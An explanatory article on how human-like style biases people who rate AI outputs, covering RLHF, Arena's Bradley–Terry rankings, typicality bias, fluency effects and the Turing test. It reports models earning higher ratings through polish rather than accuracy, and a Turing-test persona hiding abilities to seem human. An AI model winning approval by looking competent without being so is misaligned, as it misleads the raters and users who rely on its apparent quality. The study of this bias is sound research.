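# How human-like style biases people who evaluate AI outputs, and what this does to judgements of capability

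## What does it mean to rate an AI output, and when does it count as human-like?

Human evaluation of artificial intelligence means asking people to score or compare what AI systems produce. These people, called raters here, may be crowd workers, ordinary users or experts. Developers use the scores to train their models, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. Raters often cannot check whether an answer is right, or have no time to, so they judge it partly by how it reads. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing and can reproduce the style of skilled human work even when their answers are wrong. A high rating may therefore reflect an answer's style, its content, or both, which matters to anyone who uses rising ratings to measure AI progress.

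### From human writing to an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, most of it written by people, solely to predict what comes next in a passage. The base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and it produces text by drawing from those probabilities one word or word fragment at a time.

A base model outputs a continuation of its prompt, which may or may not be an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then continued with irrelevant text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties.

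Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests and good responses, which teaches it the format of a reply. Preference tuning then adjusts the model toward responses that people favour. Lambert says this stage mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. In the newest method, developers train the model on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must run.

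The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can follow requests, show raters pairs of its answers, and record which answer each rater prefers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No person reads most of the answers that shape the final assistant, and the reward model's scores are based only on the raters' past choices.

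Some of an assistant's human manner comes from the text the model first learned from, and some comes from post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Developers also train for a particular manner directly. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

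### One prompt, two answers, one vote

The most common way to collect human judgements of finished models is the preference evaluation, in which raters choose between two outputs without an answer key. The largest public example is the website Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models reply side by side. Prompts in the site's early logs include a request for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs and another for a scene from a novel about a wicked lamia. The only guidance, on Arena's *How It Works* page, is to decide which answer best fits one's needs. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied a version of the site in which visitors could pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according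 to Arena's *FAQ* only votes cast while the names are hidden count toward the rankings.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they built the site this way because of the limits of most language-model tests, which use fixed questions with known answers, often multiple choice. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but the questions can leak into training data, and the tests leave out the open-ended requests that people make, many of which have no definitive answer. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they saw no way to make thousands of strangers apply one marking scheme. The format has since spread to harder material. *DSArena* (2026) collects blind votes on complete data-science reports, which a rater could verify only by checking the data processing and modelling as well as the prose.

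Chen and colleagues set out a simple model of how raters vote. Each answer has a perceived quality, and the rater has a minimum threshold for an acceptable answer. If neither answer reaches it, the rater votes that both are bad; otherwise the answer with the higher perceived quality wins. Perceived quality depends on the answer, the task and how closely the rater looks, so a false statement that the rater never checks does not lower it.

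### Turning votes into a score

To get from millions of votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. The difference a − b is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. In practice, a computer starts from the votes and searches for the set of strengths that makes them most probable.

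Leaderboards then stretch these small numbers onto the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess:

points = constant + (400 / ln 10) × strength

One unit of log-odds equals about 174 points on the rating scale. The scale's centre is arbitrary. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks artefacts built by AI models, centres its scale on 1,000, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1,500 and notes that only differences between scores are meaningful.

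In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, put GPT-4-Turbo at 1,217 points and Claude 2.1 at 1,118, a gap of about 100. Dividing 100 by 174 gives log-odds of 0.575, or odds of 1.78 to 1. Raters should therefore prefer GPT-4-Turbo about 64% of the time, with each tie counting as half a win for both models. By the same calculation, a 20-point lead corresponds to roughly 53%, a 200-point lead to 76% and a 400-point lead to 91%.

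This calculation does not include people's reasons for voting as they did. A vote for an answer because it is correct adds as much to the winner's score as a vote for an answer because it is well presented. Reward models commonly use the same formula, with the strengths attached to individual answers, so they also use the choice without the reason for it.

### Four meanings of "human-like"

Studies of whether raters favour human-like output use "human-like" for at least four different properties, and a text can have one without the others.

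*Typicality* is how probable a text is under a base model. Base models learn from what people have written, so a highly probable text resembles a lot of existing writing. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with jokes about coffee. When asked for a coffee joke five times, a post-trained model gave the same pun each time, about a coffee that goes to the police because it "got mugged". The paper's alternative, in which cold brew is coffee that took a gap year to find itself, is less typical, though a person could just as easily have written it. Plenty of excellent human writing also scores low on typicality because it is unusual.

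Other researchers use "human-like" to mean *human-like tone*, the sense that a particular person is talking. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, compare a flat statement that the capital of Malawi is Lilongwe with a reply that opens "Happy to help!" and hedges the same answer with "pretty sure". They measure tone by how much more probable a text is after the words "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". A greeting scores high and computer code scores low. Tone is separate from authorship, since people write encyclopaedia entries with almost no human-like tone. Cheng and colleagues found that people's answers scored higher than language models' answers to the same prompts, but that ordinary web text, which people mostly wrote, generally scored lower than the models' output.

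*Competent style* means the surface marks of skilled work: fluency, confidence, orderly structure, plenty of detail and the right vocabulary. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, produced it by giving models a hidden instruction to write assertively, as if very knowledgeable about the topic, or to use long words and technical terms as an expert would. For contrast, they also instructed models to write with caution and uncertainty, or in language suited to a child. A product description written under the first kind of instruction sounds like an expert wrote it, whether or not its details are right. Competent style need not be chatty, and much professional prose is the opposite.

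Finally, an output may be *taken for human work* or labelled as such. Suppose an experimenter shows the same poem to two groups and tells one that a poet wrote it and the other that a computer did. Typicality, tone and competent style are identical, so any gap in the ratings comes from what the raters believe about the author. This factor is largely absent from Arena, where visitors know that both answers come from machines.

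Distinguishing how typical a text is from how human-like its tone is resolves some apparent contradictions. Zhang and colleagues report that raters favour more typical text, and Cheng and colleagues report that users favour text with a less human-like tone. Both can be true, because a plain, impersonal explanation can be highly typical and have very little human-like tone.

### Style bias and good writing

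Style bias is the change in an output's rating caused by its style when its substance is held fixed. Substance means what the output asserts, how it reasons, what it leaves out and, for something like code, what it does. Suppose two answers have the same substance, but one is in plain paragraphs and the other has headings and confident technical wording. If raters give the plain answer 3.5 out of 5 and the formatted one 4, the style bias is half a point. If raters instead vote between the two, they would split evenly without style bias. If the formatted answer wins 64% of the time, its style gives it an advantage of about 100 Elo points.

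"Bias" here has its statistical sense, which does not imply that anyone has made a mistake. Style can be a real part of quality. Numbered steps help a person who is repairing a boiler, and a tangled explanation may be useless even if every clause is true. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which introduced a method for separating the effects of style and substance on the leaderboard, accepts that style is part of what people prefer. A rater who sees that two answers are equally correct and picks the clearer one is expressing a legitimate preference. The rater would be mistaken to conclude that the clearer answer is also more accurate, as would anyone who later read the vote as evidence of accuracy.

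Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from a vote alone, so they have to ask raters something more specific. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers rate overall quality and another mark particular errors, including factual ones. If a change of tone alters how many factual errors people mark while the true number stays the same, taste does not adequately explain the result.

It is hard to change an answer's style without changing its substance. "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" differs from "It's Lilongwe" in style, but it also conveys less certainty, which is information a reader could use. The cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment tended to be shorter, and so contained fewer claims that could be false. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning question step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Zhang and colleagues instead compared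 pairs of answers that raters had already marked as equally correct, but this works only to the extent that style didn't influence those marks. Every estimate of style bias therefore depends on a judgement about where style ends, and experiments that rewrite an answer and then check its content again are more likely to have isolated the effect of style.

### Preferred and capable

A preference score records how often raters choose a model's outputs. Capability is what the model can do, judged by a standard that does not depend on the rater's impression, such as whether a program runs, a proof is valid or a diagnosis is right. LMSYS describes two imaginary models to show how a preference score might not match capability. Model A is strong on facts and code but terse, and it could lose the vote to Model B, which is weaker on both but writes long, well-formatted, flowery answers.

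Some evidence suggests that accuracy affects overall ratings less than one might expect. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores for 900 outputs, separately collected marks for ten kinds of error, and estimated how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and misstatements of the material supplied in the request, lowered it much less. Crowd workers also marked the errors, so the estimated effect may be small partly because they missed some, though an error that nobody notices cannot lower a preference score either. However, Chiang and colleagues found that votes on Arena agreed well with the judgements of expert raters, which would be surprising if the crowd were responding to style alone.

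A preference score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A developer can raise the score by improving how the model presents its answers, without making it more capable. A model can also get better at problems too hard for its raters to follow and gain few votes for it. Neither does much harm on verifiable tasks, because a test can show whether the answers are correct. But people use preference evaluation mainly where no such test exists, and there raters have the least evidence for checking an answer that only looks right.

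## Why would human-like style mislead someone judging competence?

When a person writes about a subject, a competent style is fairly good evidence that they understand it. Most people who can write a clear, well-organised explanation of kidney failure that uses the right terms correctly have studied the subject, so a reader who cannot check the medicine can still judge from the prose whether the writer is likely to understand it.

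In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because people who lack that quality would need too much effort or expense to fake it. Michael Spence introduced the theory in 1973. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply it to thinking and writing, along with an idea from cryptography called a proof of knowledge. In such a proof, a person shows that they know something by doing what would be nearly impossible without that knowledge, as in an exam. Both kinds of evidence depend on mental work taking effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that if AI lets novices write with as little effort as experts, writing no longer distinguishes the two groups. If AI halves the effort for everyone, some of the difference remains.

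The argument also applies to answers that a language model writes by itself. The model needs about as much computation to write an expert-sounding paragraph when the content is wrong as when it is right. But raters are used to reading human writers, for whom polish and knowledge tend to go together. A rater who cannot check the content judges it by its polish, and gives the model the credit that a person who wrote that way would probably deserve.

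In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls it "epistemia" when readers mistake linguistic plausibility for truth. He also makes the contestable claim that models cannot represent truth at all. Even if that claim is false, style can still mislead readers as long as a model's wrong answers look about as good as its right ones.

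### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that half of all answers to some set of questions are correct. When people write the answers, 80% of the correct ones are polished and 20% of the wrong ones are. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a polished answer is correct:

P(correct | polished) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.80

Now suppose a model is also right half the time, but polishes 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones:

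P(correct | polished) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

For human writers, polish is four times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones. For the model the ratio is only 1.06, so polish is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. A rater who judges the model's polished answers by the human ratio will be 80% confident in them, though only 51% are correct.

The gap is smaller with a more accurate model, but it remains. If the model is right 90% of the time and polishes its answers at the same rates, about 90% of its polished answers are correct. A rater who knows the model's overall accuracy, but still treats polish as the sign of competence it would be in a person, will estimate that 97% of them are correct. That rater expects about 3 errors in every 100 polished answers, when there are nearly 10.

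With the same numbers, ratings can fail to track capability. When the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, the share of its answers that are polished rises only from 92.5% to 94.5%, so a rater who went by polish alone would hardly notice the improvement. Suppose instead that a developer starts with a model that polishes its answers at the human rates, so that half of them are polished, and trains it to polish at the higher rates without making it more accurate. The polished share rises from 50% to 92.5%, and the same rater would think the model had improved greatly.

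Real raters use more than polish to judge competence, and they may learn that the two no longer go together as often as they did. How badly polish misleads them depends on how fast they learn this.

### Why easy reading feels true

Zhang and colleagues measured raters' preference for typical text and explain it with older findings from cognitive psychology. Three of these findings lead to different predictions about how people rate text.

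Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take something in. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review experiments in which ease alone made statements seem truer. People were more likely to call on-screen claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the letters contrasted sharply with the background. Readers also found an aphorism more convincing when it rhymed. Repetition has a similar effect, which *Is it all about the feeling?* reports has been replicated more than 50 times. The effect of repetition is moderate. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, 71 students called repeated statements true 59% of the time, where 50% would have meant that repetition made no difference.

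Fluency effects imply that clean layout, familiar wording and a coherent order will make raters judge a text as truer as well as more readable. The effect is stronger when the ease is unexpected, so smooth explanations of subjects that readers expect to find hard may gain the most. Giving raters more time might not help much by itself. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) reports that the effect of repetition on belief does not grow under time pressure, which suggests that haste is not its main cause.

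People tend to like things more after encountering them often, which is called the mere exposure effect. This effect predicts that raters will prefer stock phrases and familiar formats, whether or not they think them more accurate, and that people who read a lot of AI-written text will come to like its style.

Schema congruity is how well something fits the reader's existing idea of what it should be. When the fit is good, people accept the thing with less critical thought. Raters are therefore likely to scrutinize an answer less, and miss more of its errors, when it is set out like a proper legal memo than when it is disorderly.

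None of the three explanations fully accounts for the appeal of competent style. Long words and dense technical sentences are hard to read, so the fluency explanation predicts lower ratings for them, but the costly-signal explanation predicts higher ratings because such prose is hard for a novice to write. The fluency experiments also used mostly single statements and short phrases, while a page-long answer gives a rater much more information to judge.

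Trusting fluent statements is often sensible. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' rule to show that if most statements a person encounters are true, and repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent, then a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false. People can also unlearn this habit. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants practised on statements they knew to be true or false, and the easy-to-read ones were always false. Afterwards they judged hard-to-read statements to be truer than easy-to-read ones, and the same training led them to judge repeated statements to be less true than new ones.

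That learning required feedback, which preference evaluations rarely provide. A visitor to Arena never finds out which answer was right.

### Where AI has already made polish cheap

Employers do get feedback, because they see whether the person they hired finishes the job. On Freelancer.com, an online labour market, workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) scored how closely proposals for coding jobs were tailored to the job post. Before language models came into wide use, a one standard deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, tailoring no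 longer predicted completion, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates, based on the earlier data, of what would happen if the cue were lost completely. They do not measure what happened on the site.

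In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same platform reacted when it gave some workers a one-click proposal writer in April 2023. The correlation between how tailored a proposal was and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. This is good evidence that people don't keep trusting a cue indefinitely after it stops working. But these employers, unlike someone comparing two anonymous chatbot answers, were spending their own money and could check reputation scores.

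In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) found that knowing a writer used AI does not restore the information that AI use removes about the writer's expertise. In their experiment, 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field they knew and in one they did not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

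These evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, but their average estimate of the chance that the writer was an expert stayed at 45%, so they had discounted the polish. ChatGPT still increased their errors by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure, because experts and novices now sounded more alike. The rise in plain squared error was too small to distinguish from chance, but the other measures showed a clearer effect. In the worked example, these evaluators would be raters who have learned the model's true rates and lowered their estimate from 80% to 51%, which is still not much help in telling good answers from bad.

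Cowgill and colleagues show mathematically that AI can make evaluators more accurate, rather than less, if it helps experts sufficiently more than it helps novices. This happened among writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts in that group more, perhaps because they knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct it well, and evaluators found those experts easier to identify.

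Scientific papers offer a larger but less controlled test. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that up to 22% of the text in computer science papers was AI-modified by September 2024. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether complex writing was still associated with good work. They built a detector of AI-modified text by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, then applied it to more than 260,000 manuscripts from three preprint archives and a machine learning conference. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and quality by whether a manuscript had been published in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024 or, for the conference's 7,243 submissions, by the reviewers' scores.

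More complex writing was associated with better outcomes in manuscripts where the detector found no AI help, but with worse outcomes in AI-assisted ones. This pattern held in all three archives and at the conference.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science. Their data are consistent with this, but don't show that the language misled reviewers. If reviewers had relied on complexity, the complex AI-assisted papers should have done well, and they did not. Either reviewers recognised the weak science, or they marked papers down for sounding like AI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures quality by reviewers' verdicts. The detector also misses authors who edit heavily, so the papers it flagged may overrepresent careless use of AI. The study is therefore better evidence that complex language is no longer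 a reliable sign of quality than that it still misleads people.

### From one good answer to the next

People also apply what they know about human abilities to machines. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do long division, so an employer need not test both. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of inference the human generalization function, which describes how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it will get another right.

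The researchers measured this with a survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had done on a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey used questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests and produced 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so in later rounds the researchers favored pairs that were likely to prompt a revision.

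Some of the inferences were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity, and respondents who saw this became more confident that it could do a line of plain arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another case, the model correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions, then failed an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by training BERT, a small older language model, to predict how people's beliefs change, then checking the predicted beliefs against each model's answers. Let b be the predicted belief that the model will be right. A question the model gets right scores b, and one it gets wrong scores α(1 − b), where a larger α gives misplaced confidence more weight. With mistakes and successes weighted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At the strictest setting, which represents a person who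 uses a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

That reversal is striking but small. At the strictest setting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and the two figures mean people would have been a little over 60% confident about those questions in either case. These beliefs were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, and the models are several generations old. The survey's failed inferences are more useful because they involved no difference in style. They show that even a rater who ignored polish and correctly verified one answer could overestimate what else the model can do.

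### The Turing test

Alan Turing's 1950 test is the classic case of treating human resemblance as a sign of intelligence. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), Turing reasoned that if people cannot tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He meant the test to be demanding, since the interrogator could bring up almost any subject.

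Critics of the Turing test argued that people are too easily impressed. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that produced its replies from simple rules, yet users credited it with human qualities. This tendency, now known as the ELIZA effect, gives the critics a reason to doubt that fooling an interrogator proves much.

Jones and Bergen ran a three-party Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes. Random guessing would correctly identify the machine half the time.

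| System | Instructions | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it and the two models after a trial of five prompts and seven models. The minimal prompt gave the models the same background information and the same instruction to convince the interrogator, but no persona. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without giving it any new knowledge of mathematics, medicine or other subjects useful at work.

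ELIZA's tie with GPT-4o is even harder to explain if the test measures intelligence, because GPT-4o could write programs and answer exam questions and ELIZA could do neither. Gullibility only partly explains the tie, since some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

Few interrogators tested intelligence in Turing's sense. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Their most common reason for a verdict was how the witness wrote. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so a machine had to hide some of its abilities to pass. The persona succeeded through its human-like tone, but it would have made a poor impression on someone looking for a competent style. Raters looking for an expert and interrogators looking for a human can both go wrong by judging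 from style.

Jones and Bergen defend the result as evidence of ability. They point out that a developer could train the persona into the model, and that the ease with which a model takes on a new role is part of what makes it capable. They also argue that tricks of grammar and vocabulary cannot be enough, because in every game the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. Their argument is largely right, because to keep up a character for five minutes, a model has to follow an unpredictable conversation, stay consistent with what it has said about itself and leave out what such a person would not know. These skills are useful in fiction, customer service and fraud, but they don't indicate whether the model's account of kidney failure is correct.

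A rater with expert knowledge who questioned a model at length could judge its competence better than one who reads a single polished answer and votes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that questioning someone can establish their knowledge more easily than a fixed text can, because the author of a fixed text would have to answer every possible question in advance. An interrogator who knows medicine can ask what happens if the patient is also diabetic, and keep asking questions until an imitation doctor would have to be as good as a real one to answer them.

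## Do raters favour text that resembles human writing?

Raters' preferences depend on the kind of resemblance. They tend to favour typical text, to which a base model assigns high probability, although the most typical text is not the most human-like. In tone, they have at most a slight preference for answers that sound less human. They also choose a passage more often when they believe a person wrote it, although ordinary readers often choose the AI version when the passages are unlabelled.

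### A taste for typical text

The most direct test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They suppose that raters' choices reward an answer y to a prompt x as follows:

reward = r_true + α × log π_ref(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is the answer's true usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability a base model gives it, and the noise is the same for every answer to a prompt. α is the strength of the typicality bias. When α is positive, raters tend to choose the more typical of two equally useful answers, and when it is zero, typicality doesn't affect their choice between them.

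To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model and found that the more typical answer in a pair, meaning the one with the higher average, tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM (both ±0.07), and chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

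An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. It would win about 59% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 60 to 67 points on a leaderboard like Arena's. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was a little lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

They also looked at four other preference datasets, taking 2,500 pairs from each and counting how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. This is weaker evidence, because most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating to hold fixed. The labels in one of them, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so they aren't direct evidence about people.

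### How a slight preference could narrow a model

A modest bias in the ratings can have a larger effect on a model trained with them. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, here taken to be the base model, and β sets the penalty for moving. This problem has a known solution:

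π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(reward / β)

The trained model therefore takes the base model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. Now put Zhang and colleagues' reward into the exponent. The typicality term becomes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. That leaves

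π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gap between probable and improbable answers. Suppose a base model tells one of two equally good jokes with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the odds don't change. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so the probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.31. If α is four times β, γ is 5 and the odds become 7.6 to 1, so the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12.

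In extreme cases, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which researchers call mode collapse. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a post-trained model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. The bias should matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers, because when one answer is much more useful than the others, its usefulness (r_true) can outweigh typicality.

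The measured α of 0.57 needs rescaling before it goes into the formula for γ, because the HelpSteer estimate is per unit of *average* log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If both answers are 200 tokens long and β is 0.1, using 0.57 directly gives a γ of 6.7, but dividing it by 200 first gives 1.03.

Even a γ of 1.03 can matter, because the probabilities of two long texts differ by enormous factors. If β is 0.1 and one of the 200-token answers averages 0.3 more log-probability per token than the other, the bias multiplies its odds by exp(0.57 × 0.3 / 0.1), or about 5.5. If β is 1, the factor is only 1.2. How much typicality bias narrows a real model's outputs depends on β and on how much the candidate answers differ in log-probability, neither of which can be determined from the HelpSteer estimate.

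### Is it really typicality that raters like?

People also supplied the correctness ratings that Zhang and colleagues used to match their pairs, and errors in those ratings could bias α in either direction. If typical wording makes claims seem truer, a typical answer can earn the same rating with less accuracy, so matching on ratings hides part of the bias. But two answers with the same rating can still differ in accuracy. If the more accurate one also tends to be more typical, perhaps because people repeat true statements more often than false ones, then α includes some preference for accuracy.

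Length is another possible confounder, since the regression has no term for it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) explain in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that short texts can score as more surprising per token. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model has little context for them, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. One of their models replied to a story prompt with the single word "Silence", which scored as roughly three times as surprising per token as an ordinary story. They fixed this by giving the scoring model the prompt first. Zhang and colleagues' formula also conditions on the prompt, so it should avoid the worst of the problem. But if longer answers are still somewhat more predictable per token, and raters like the extra detail, part of α reflects a preference for length.

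Probable text may also be clearer, in which case the raters are right to prefer it. In *Glitter*, Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) study the readability of administrative documents, building on a theory that links the predictability of words to how easily people process them. They also point out that some texts are highly predictable to a language model but incomprehensible to human readers. Standard legal boilerplate might be an example. Typicality and clarity therefore overlap but differ, and we can't tell from HelpSteer's ratings which one raters were responding to.

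The most important objection here is that human writing is not the most probable text, since people regularly choose words that a model would have rated unlikely. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier research on this, along with a finding that very improbable generated text is often incoherent and very probable text is also poor. A preference for typical text could therefore move a model toward human writing or past it, depending on how probable the model's text already is.

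Their own experiment suggests that post-training makes text more predictable. They took two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had the version from each stage of training write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then used a base model from the other family to measure the stories' surprisal per token, which is lower when text is more predictable. Surprisal was 7 to 9% lower for the post-trained versions than for the base model in OLMo-2, and 24 to 25% lower in Zephyr. Almost all of the drop came with instruction tuning, before any training on preferences.

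Models can lose much of their variety before preference tuning, which counts against the idea that raters' taste narrows them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss through several versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. A version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning during instruction tuning and another 4% during preference tuning. A general-purpose version lost 38% during instruction tuning and another 23% during preference tuning. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

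Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the training examples. The reasoning version learned from the output of just two other models, while the general-purpose version learned from a wider mixture. Those other models had already gone through post-training, so raters' preferences may have reached the training examples that way, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

Some of the lost variety was harmless because it came from the model making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on a set of short programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

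Models do not always give less varied answers than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four small models with human survey respondents and programmers. On the surveys, two independent answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often for three of the four models as for people. On programming problems, the similarity between two solutions from a model ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models varied more than people. Further training on human answers brought models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it.

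The sameness of chatbot output is poor evidence for a typicality bias in raters, because the choice of training examples can produce that sameness even without the bias. None of this refutes the HelpSteer result.

### Other evidence on typicality

Experiments outside HelpSteer have had mixed results. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026), 50 people chose their favourite from sets of eight AI-generated designs, two of which lay near the centre of the set. They chose a central design 34% of the time when the designs were similar and 56% of the time when they varied widely, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They gave much the same reasons for choosing central designs as for choosing others, so they may not have noticed this preference. The results fit a general preference for the typical, but findings about pictures may not apply to prose.

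Evidence from vocabulary suggests that raters do not favour human-like text. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts from 2020, and compared the words the two models used. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times per million in the post-trained model's. Of 814 words that post-training had significantly boosted, 813 were also more common in the post-trained model's text than in the original human abstracts.

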